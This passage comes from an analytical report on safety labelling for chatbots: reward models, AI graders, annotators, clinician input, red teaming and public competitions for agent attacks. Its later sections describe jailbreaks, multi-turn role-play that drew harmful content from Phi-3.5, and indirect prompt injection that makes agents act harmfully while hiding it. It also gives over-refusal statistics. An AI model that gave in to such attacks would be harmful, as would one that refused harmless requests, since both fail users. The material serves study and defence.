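| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

On all the later batches they had not been trained on, the reward models matched annotators' choices for 50–62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining with the new batch added brought accuracy back up without lowering it much on older batches. The newer labels didn't noticeably improve accuracy on older batches either, so Nie and colleagues concluded that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences.

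The *Llama 2* team also collected new comparisons for each round because both the conversations and the models change between batches. Once a model has stopped making its earlier mistakes, older comparisons offer little guidance on the differences that remain. If the reward model picks the preferred response only about 50% of the time, much of the training signal in reinforcement learning would be noise, so a developer needs fresh labels before the next round.

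Fresh prompts help in reinforcement learning. Meta used it to train two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

Both experiments concern engagement. Labels for settled safety rules may stay valid longer, since working malware breaks the rules whichever model wrote it. But a reward model trained to detect blunt refusals and obvious harm may need new labels once the language model gives subtler answers.

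### AI graders

Collecting labels this often is expensive, and having a language model supply them can reduce the cost. In 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between responses according to written principles and a reward model is trained on those choices. Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the grader to decide what "harmful" means.

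Their alternative, rule-based rewards, breaks the policy down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the developer adds the results to the ordinary reward during reinforcement learning:

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here *r* comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the response is judgemental, and each *w* is the weight given to it. To set the weights, the team had a model write sets of four responses whose order the policy determined. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response containing the forbidden content. A fitting program then reduced this penalty for each pair:

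penalty = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse response − total reward of better response)

If the perfect refusal scores 2.5 and a scolding one 2.0, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty falls to zero once the better response leads by a full point.

The researchers hand-labelled 518 responses to tune the grader's instructions. On those responses, the largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, so the method depends heavily on a capable grader. Team members then compared the trained models without knowing which was which.

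| Training data | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules and an AI grader added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The AI grader produced the better balance but not the safest model. The test used only 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a hard refusal. The human labels also came from the dataset with too few bad refusals, which the researchers had patched by hand, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap. The AI grader has a clearer advantage in speed, because when a policy changes, the developer can rewrite a rule and apply it to all the data at once, whereas people may have to label thousands of responses again.

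More recent systems differ in how much they leave to the grader. For *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a Llama 3 model scored responses on 100 safety rules, and the researchers trained a second model to pick the five rules most relevant to the difference between two responses. The grader in *AIR* (2025) had more freedom. In one version, it read two responses side by side and scored each from 0 to 9 for overall quality, with only a short description of each range of scores. Peng and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to label the data for WildReward. According to Meta's 2026 account of its characters, the company still relies on people for the main preference labels and uses AI judges mostly to monitor faults such as false refusals and preaching.

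Safety training can make a model worse at grading harmful material. For *SPA-VL* (2024), a dataset of safety preferences about images and text, GPT-4V chose between responses, and the researchers kept only the choices it made in both of two queries. GPT-4V sometimes declined to judge harmful material, so a Gemini model judged those cases. Mu and colleagues used a grader without safety training because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

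People still decide the policy, write the rules and check the grader. Software and human annotators can disagree even about which requests are harmless. Human labels agreed with OpenAI's software on 85% of the prompts it marked for compliance. A grader's mistakes can also go unnoticed if the same grader both trains and tests a model, so Mu and colleagues added their human comparison. Annotators for *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) did a similar check on models after training. Each judged 450 pairs of responses, with the model names hidden and the order shuffled for every question.

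### Conditions of work

Commercial annotators often work under conditions that make careful judgement difficult. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a Guardian report on the contract workers who rate responses from Google's Gemini. One described a task much like those above, choosing which of two responses better fitted the guidelines and rating any violations. Another said that tightening limits had made her doubt the quality of her work. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that many also had to keep up with rapidly changing guidelines, which could lead to the contradictory labels that Meta tried to avoid.

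AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers, suggests that these complaints are common. Among workers who were given an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and the median wage was $15 an hour. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and the workers judged their own accuracy, so it can't establish how many labels were wrong.

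The best evidence about the health of people who label violent or sexual material comes from content moderators, who review posts rather than chatbot responses. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and studied another 45 people in the United States. About 26% of moderators had symptoms above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42–49% were above the threshold for depression. In the American group, moderators had much more severe trauma symptoms than data labellers and technical support staff whose jobs did not normally involve much graphic material. Moderators who thought worse of their workplace culture tended to be more depressed, which suggests that employers could reduce the harm even when someone has to see the material.

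Gauthier and colleagues measured workers' health, not the accuracy of their decisions, so any effect on labels is an inference, but emotional numbing could cause one. Siasat's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* reports that Monsumi Murmu, who reviews hundreds of violent and abusive images and videos a day to train AI systems, said she could not sleep at first and later felt "blank". An annotator in that state might rate the same material as milder than she did in her first week, and a reward model trained on her ratings would learn the change as if the labelling standard had changed. Earlier research cited in *AURA* (2024) also links labelling and testing harmful content to burnout and altered beliefs, though data from commercial workplaces are scarce.

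Poor instructions affect labels more directly. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that guidelines for rating Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes told contractors to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not require a "rigorous fact check". An example in the training documents asked them to judge whether Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, was helpful and true. A contractor who followed those instructions could approve a wrong dose in good faith, and training on that label would make the model more likely to repeat the error.

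## How clinicians and other experts shape a model's responses

Developers ask clinicians to help decide how a chatbot should respond to people such as a man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. A contractor can look up lisinopril to check whether a chatbot gave the wrong dose, but a web search won't show what a good answer to this man would be.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how more than 170 mental health experts contributed to the update. It dealt with severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, with suicide and self-harm, and with emotional reliance, where a user becomes attached to the model at the expense of other people, their own well-being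 or their obligations.

### From a definition to a retrained model

OpenAI divides the work into five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risk, and measure again. In one of the company's published examples, a user tells ChatGPT that he would rather talk to it than to real people, which could be a compliment or a sign that he has stopped seeing his friends.

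OpenAI defines the problem in a taxonomy, a guide that describes a kind of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses to it. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment. The one for mental health covers psychosis and mania as well as weaker signals, such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI then estimates how often the problem occurs, using real conversations, user research and tests on hard cases. Real conversations alone give unreliable estimates because the problems are rare, with only about 0.15% of weekly users showing explicit signs of planning suicide.

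Clinicians review the definitions and policies at the third step, after OpenAI has drafted them. Reviewers at that stage can correct mistakes within a category but are less likely to add a category that the developer left out. The three areas of the October update did not include eating disorders, although OpenAI had announced in September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it was adding clinicians who specialised in them.

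OpenAI's mitigations combine further training with changes to the product. When a user says he prefers it to people, the retrained model thanks him, says it should add to what others give him and not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. OpenAI also gave more users access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take a break. It then repeated its measurements. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for later models, which makes it more likely to notice if a future version gets worse.

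### Four tasks for the clinicians

The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and advising on the general approach. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each job, which matters because a hundred people who each gave an hour of advice would probably have less effect on a model than a dozen who wrote examples for it.

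Developers can use an ideal response written by a clinician directly in supervised fine-tuning, but clinicians are used to seeing patients in person. A psychiatrist can watch a patient's face, call a relative and book an appointment for the next day. A chatbot has only the text, and the user may never return, so a reply that would be right from a psychiatrist could include promises the model can't keep.

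A clinician's analysis of a response can have a wider effect than a rewritten answer, which adds a single example. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that planes are targeting him and putting thoughts into his head. The new model tells him that no aircraft can do that, leads him through calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. One clinician might worry that such a flat denial will lose his trust. Another might approve of the denial but find the reply far too long for someone who is terrified. If comments like these lead OpenAI to revise the taxonomy, they change how it judges every later response of that kind.

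Developers can use ratings to see which of two models did better and to check whether automated graders agree with specialists. General advice is the hardest of the four to trace, because it may change a policy or a product feature, or have no effect.

Experts can also write down their standard in advance so that others can apply it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that more than 90 physicians built custom rubrics for judging long conversations. A rubric is a list of things a response should or should not contain, often with points attached. For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist might give 5 points for warning that many cold remedies contain the drug, 3 for asking which remedy the woman is taking and 2 for stating the correct daily maximum. The pharmacist might also subtract 6 points for saying the combination is safe. The chatbot's original answer would score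 2 out of 10.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, works this way. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks responses against them. The method suits questions like the one about paracetamol because pharmacists broadly agree on the facts. In a conversation about despair, a criterion such as "responds with warmth" is as vague as the broad principles that Mu and colleagues criticised, and a reply can meet every criterion and still sound impersonal.

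Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, about how its Claude models should respond to users who mention self-harm. It wanted Claude to avoid refusing such conversations outright or misreading what the user meant. Developers would benefit from consulting both crisis services and psychiatrists. People who run crisis services may know better which words keep someone talking and which helplines are open at night, while psychiatrists are better placed to recognise the early signs of mania.

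### What improved, and compared with what

OpenAI published three sets of results for the October update.

| Area | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Automated test: compliant responses, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Real traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
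| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The three figures in a row can't be treated as measurements of one improvement, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. In the first row, failures on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, so the August GPT-5 failed about nine times as often as the new model, while the clinicians found that GPT-4o failed about 1.6 times as often. If both had measured the same thing, the August GPT-5 would have failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 for self-harm and nearly 10 for emotional reliance. It is far more likely that the tests measured different things.

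The automated test measures compliance with OpenAI's taxonomies, which the company also used to train the model. A large rise in compliance therefore shows that the model learned to follow the taxonomies, but it is much weaker evidence that they describe the right behavior. OpenAI also picked test conversations that were likely to draw undesired responses. If it chose cases the August model had failed, almost any new model would have looked better on them.

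The figures for real traffic reflect more than the training. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to both the new model and additional safeguards, so the figure can't show how much the clinicians' examples and ratings contributed.

The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence of the three, because people with relevant training read the responses. But OpenAI gives only the relative change. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't mention whether the raters knew which model wrote each response. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but it recruited them, chose the prompts and decided which results to publish.

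### How far the clinicians agreed

OpenAI reports that clinicians reached the same conclusion about a response 71% to 77% of the time. These figures are less impressive given that some agreement is expected by chance. Two people who each flipped a coin to label responses "desirable" or "undesirable" would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If each of two raters calls a share *p* of responses undesirable, then

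chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At an observed agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa depends on the share of responses the clinicians judged undesirable. If they judged half undesirable, two raters labelling at random at that rate would agree on 50% of responses, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If they judged a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19.

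| Share judged undesirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of responses that clinicians objected to, so readers can't tell which row applies. It describes the reliability as "fair", which means 0.21 to 0.40 on a scale that researchers often use for kappa. At 74% agreement, kappa would fall in that range if clinicians objected to between a fifth and a third of the responses. But OpenAI may have meant "fair" in its everyday sense.

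The clinicians' comparison still has some value despite the low kappa. If their disagreements were random errors, OpenAI's reported reductions of 39% to 52% would understate the real improvement. For example, two raters who each mislabel about 15% of responses at random will agree on 74% of them. If the old model really fails 40% of the time and the new one 20%, such raters will record failure rates of about 43% and 29%, which is a drop of a third instead of the true drop of a half.

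The assumption may well be wrong. Psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors learn different ways of talking to patients, and clinicians from 60 countries work with very different emergency services. If a whole profession or region prefers a different kind of answer, the result depends on whom OpenAI asked. The company could settle much of this by publishing how much clinicians agree within and between professions.

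### What to train on when experts disagree

The simplest rule is to train on the majority's choice. Meta's experiment suggested that even one label per pair is enough for training, but a wrong label about how engaging a chat was does little harm. When one clinician in four thinks a reply could push someone towards suicide, it would be reckless to treat her label as noise without finding out why she objected.

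Raters can resolve some disagreements by talking. One rater may have missed a sentence and only need to reread it. Or the conversation being rated may leave out something both raters would want to know, such as the user's age, and the taxonomy should then cover the two cases separately. The remaining disagreements are about good practice, and a developer can handle them in several ways.

It can train the reward model on the split itself. Say a share *q* of clinicians prefer response A to response B, and *d* is the difference between the reward model's scores for them. The penalty from the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

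penalty = −q × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−d)

and it is lowest when sigmoid(d) = q. If three clinicians in four prefer A, the reward model should learn a gap of log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1 points. With only the majority's label, nothing in the penalty tells it to stop widening the gap. The smaller gap is more honest about what the experts think. It is also easier for other parts of the reward to outweigh. If a signal for whether users like a response adds 1.5 points to B, the model will learn to give the answer that most clinicians rejected.

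Leaving contested cases out of training has a similar drawback, because the model will still have to answer users in such cases, and the rest of its training will determine how it responds.

A more cautious developer could let any single clinician veto a response. This catches more dangerous replies but produces many false alarms. If each of four clinicians independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a good reply, at least one will object 34% of the time. A model trained under that rule may start sending people to a hotline when they mention a bad day at work. A veto makes sense for errors that can't be undone, such as giving a suicidal person a method. For questions of tone, where several answers are acceptable, using the split in clinicians' opinions works better. OpenAI presents its agreement figures as a way to learn where professional opinions differ, but it doesn't explain in its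 announcement how it handles responses that clinicians disagree about.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A clinician who rates a single response may miss signs of danger earlier in the conversation. A question about the maximum dose of paracetamol, routine when someone has a cold, is alarming if the user wrote an hour earlier that he couldn't go on.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress in a conversation to interpret a later request, refuse the harmful details and steer the user towards support. ChatGPT doesn't have this history when a new conversation starts, so OpenAI added a separate model that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant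 to a serious safety concern.

Here psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, influenced more than the wording of replies. They advised on when the system should write a summary, how much of the past was relevant and how long the model should take it into account. These are clinical questions, since a crisis may pass in a day or last for months, but they also involve privacy. A user who has recovered may not want a chatbot to treat him as fragile, and clinical training doesn't settle how much weight to give that wish.

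In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the model had responded safely 40% of the time, a 50% improvement could mean a new rate of 60% or, counted in percentage points, 90%.

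These figures also seem inconsistent with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by 50%, so the May 2026 tests must have been harder or measured something else. They may have come from the methods for simulating long mental-health conversations that OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced in February. Harder tests are welcome, but they prevent outsiders from following progress from one announcement to the next.

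OpenAI also had the summaries scored more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention, because a false note about suicidal thoughts could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a conversation about something else. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries, but that average could easily hide harm to a few people from wrong notes.

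### What outside testers found

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, had its own experts test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI on teenagers' accounts. Its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but failed across a wider range of conditions: anxiety, depression, ADHD, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Developers seem to have made most progress where the danger was most obvious. The finding about mania and psychosis is awkward for OpenAI, which had made them a priority a month earlier, although the summary does not separate ChatGPT's results from those of the other chatbots.

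The organisation tested ChatGPT again a year later. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, filters and features for 13- to 17-year-olds' accounts. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran the same prompts on teenage accounts before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. This was a good precaution, since reviewers who have already read a fluent reply may persuade themselves that nothing is missing from it.

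Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that after the launch, ChatGPT left out a referral in response to more than a quarter of the prompts that warranted one. The share of replies to these prompts that included a hotline number fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that referred the user to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The share that advised talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Replies also became about half as long, which may have left less room for phone numbers.

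The same experts considered much of the crisis content "clinically sound", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). But a reply can be kind, accurate and well judged and still omit a crisis line number that someone urgently needs. A yes-or-no criterion catches this omission, which a rating of overall quality would tend to miss.

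The before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Common Sense Media acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. Common Sense Media also acknowledges that it didn't calculate how much its reviewers agreed with each other, so its experts' judgements are even harder to weigh than those of OpenAI's clinicians.

OpenAI rejected the findings, arguing that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. This objection applies to another part of the study, in which testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts and no linked parent received an alert. OpenAI told the organisation that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long. The delay can't explain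 a missing hotline number, because showing one doesn't depend on a parent's account.

Neither side is neutral. Common Sense Media sponsored a California law on chatbot safety, and the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the conclusions. Still, the outside testers reported the share of responses that contained a referral, which is more informative than a percentage improvement from an unstated starting point.

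### Advice that OpenAI could decline

Clinicians who write or rate responses affect the model through its training data and test results, while advisers on a council depend on the company to act on their advice.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the council on 14 October. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported that it had eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Their role was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Some had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI kept the final say, writing in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It had written much the same in September.

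The first public conflict began within hours of the council's introduction, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the council's members unanimously opposed this "adult mode" when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

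OpenAI justified adult mode by appealing to adults' freedom. Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and wrote that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI planned to allow only text. To keep minors out, the company relied on software that estimates a user's age. At one point, the software had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that rate would let in as many as 12 million. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

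One reasonable argument for OpenAI's position is that psychologists can estimate how likely a product is to foster dependence but have no special authority to decide how much risk an adult may take. That argument is much weaker for children. Adults' freedom to choose doesn't resolve the council's second objection if the software can't keep children out.

OpenAI did not launch the feature. After missing a December 2025 launch date, it postponed the launch again in early March 2026, saying that other work mattered more to users. Later that month, a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the mode was "on hold", with no clear timeline, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Crítica opinion column *ChatGPT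 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council got the outcome it wanted, but its advice was only one of several pressures. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes employees who doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and engineers who found that training on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors saw too little profit to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation, and the outlet suggests this objection may have been decisive. The research that OpenAI promised addresses emotional attachment, the danger the council had raised, so the council's warning may have shaped the terms of the delay. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the warning alone would have delayed the feature.

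OpenAI took the council's advice on the tone of parental alerts, where following it required almost no sacrifice. It initially went against the council's advice by continuing with adult mode, which Altman reportedly expected to increase growth and revenue. Two decisions don't establish a pattern, but they show why the number of experts a developer consults is a poor measure of their influence. It would help to know whether the experts can delay a release or publish a dissent, and whether the developer must answer their objections in writing.

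Outside pressure can make some of this advice compulsory. Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks from July 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI endorsed the bill, though the Los Angeles Times reports that ChatGPT failed Common Sense Media's tests on all three points. In October, the attorneys general of eight American states also sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

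## Red teaming by people and the repairs that follow

Developers ask clinicians to show what a good response looks like, and they ask red teamers to elicit bad ones. Red teamers range from a developer's own staff to outsiders competing for prizes, and they differ in how much of the system they can see.

### Who attacks, and with what access

Internal red teams usually have the most information about the system they are testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, much of the internal red teaming drew on the model's private reasoning and on unpublished safeguard policies. Testers who can read both learn why an attack failed and can adjust the next one. But they work for the company that made the model and may share its blind spots.

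Four private red-teaming firms attacked Astra through a testing connection that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Security researchers call this grey-box access because the testers can see more than an ordinary customer but less than staff. OpenAI works with such firms over several launches, so the firms have time to learn its policies and refine their methods.

Paid crowd workers typically get a chat window and written instructions. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from such workers. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, and some were much better at attacking than others. Anthropic used the attacks to train the reward models that scored responses for harmlessness, so the topics the workers thought of influenced what later models learned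 to refuse.

Bounty hunters earn money only if they find something that meets the developer's conditions. Almost anyone can enter a public competition. The organisers give each participant a specific harmful outcome to aim for, and hide the models' names so that nobody can single out a particular company.

### What a usable finding contains

A red teamer's report is easier to act on if it includes the whole conversation, rather than just a note that "the model gave dangerous advice". The danger may lie in an earlier message, as when a user hints at suicide before asking about paracetamol. A good report also includes the model version and the harm category, which the developer uses to work out which policy applies and which specialist should check the case.

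The report should also record how severe the failure is. Microsoft's automated safety tests, for example, rate most kinds of harm from 0 (none) to 7 (severe). OpenAI assesses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's training to refuse, in two steps. It first measures how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks, and then whether the jailbreak makes the model less competent, since a criminal gains little from one that ruins the answers.

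Finally, the developer needs to know how often the attack works, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Under its bounty for safety problems, OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked AI agent only if the attack succeeds at least half the time (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). A high success rate makes repairs easier to check. Suppose a repair did nothing. An attack that works half the time would fail ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 cases, while one that works 5% of the time would do so in 60% of cases. But an attacker who can make 20 attempts with the weaker method still has a 64% chance of success, so a developer that ignores reports of such attacks leaves a real risk in place.

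### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft fed red-teaming findings back into the safety training of Phi-3, a family of small models it released in 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step cycle that Microsoft repeated several times.

The team began the cycle by curating data. It took public safety datasets, had GPT-4 write new responses for them, and added examples aimed at risks that the red team had reported. It mixed these with ordinary training data and used the result for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The team then used automated tests of safety and general quality to help choose among versions trained on different mixtures.

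Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the training team, then attacked the chosen versions. Its testers played two characters: a "low-skilled adversary", a typical user who asks for harmful content directly, and an "intermediate adversary", who tried to defeat the safeguards by disguising requests in publicly known ways or gradually steering a conversation towards them. The team used software to help generate and score the attacks, and staff checked the scores by hand. The testers also considered things that a benchmark can't measure, such as whether users were likely to trust the model.

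In the last step, the team used the test results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, which determined what data to prepare for the next round.

After several rounds, harmful responses to a set of the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average. This figure may overstate the improvement, because the red team's findings had also guided the repairs, and Haider and colleagues don't say whether they kept these prompts out of training. For example, suppose half of a set of 200 prompts inspired new training data. Before the repairs, the model responds harmfully to 40 prompts in each half. Afterwards, it responds harmfully to 2 of the prompts that guided the repairs and 18 of the others. Harmful responses have fallen by 75% overall, from 80 to 20, but by only 55%, from 40 to 18, on the prompts that played no part in the repairs.

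Haider and colleagues also conclude that repeating the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can. Their comparison can't establish this, because it covers the models only before the work and after several rounds. Most of the improvement might have come from the first round.

### The price in refusals

Microsoft measured over-refusal with XSTest, a public test of 250 harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous at first sight, and 200 harmful ones.

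| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft's Phi-3-small failed to refuse 7 harmful prompts and needlessly refused 66 harmless ones. Meta's Llama-3-8B failed to refuse 37 harmful prompts and needlessly refused 6 harmless ones. Phi-3-small therefore refused 30 more harmful prompts than Llama-3-8B, but also 60 more harmless ones. That tradeoff may be acceptable in a children's app but not in a medical reference tool.

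The same defence does not apply to Phi-3-medium. It refused slightly fewer harmful prompts than Llama-3-8B and about five times as many harmless ones, a difference that Haider and colleagues describe as slight. Llama's result suggests that a developer can avoid some refusals of harmless prompts without making the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

A cycle driven by a red team may well push a model towards refusing too much, because testers whose job is to find harmful answers have little reason to report harmless questions that the model declined. The developer has to learn about those refusals from other sources, such as users who complain.

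The same trade-off appears in recent models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

### What a change of testers revealed

The red team had tested the original Phi-3 models only in English. When Microsoft announced its multilingual Phi-3.5 models in August 2024, it enlisted fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English to attack one of them, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand.

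Microsoft tested the model in four languages to look for gaps between them. In all four, the model typically refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-play extended over several turns drew out sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech. Testers set some of the role-play in Dutch or Chinese cultural contexts, and the model produced similar content when they prompted it in English.

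The findings weren't entirely due to the new testers, since they were attacking a different model. Their method may also have mattered more than their languages, because role-play takes patience and improvisation. Fluency did help with a smaller finding, that the model often refused in English when the user had written in another language. The team didn't extensively test less widely used languages, and safety training in English may carry over less well to them.

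### Large public competitions

More recent red teaming often targets agents, models that can read emails, browse websites, run code and take other actions for a user. An attacker can manipulate an agent without talking to it by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. This method is called indirect prompt injection.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, runs public competitions to find such weaknesses. Sponsors include the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and major AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in March and April 2025 that covered direct and indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to indirect attacks.

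| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates don't show that security stayed the same, because the competitions used different models and the second set a harder task for attackers. In most of the second competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

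Published success rates also depend on how researchers count. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, each of which can include several attempts, and got an overall rate of 12.7%. The rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones.

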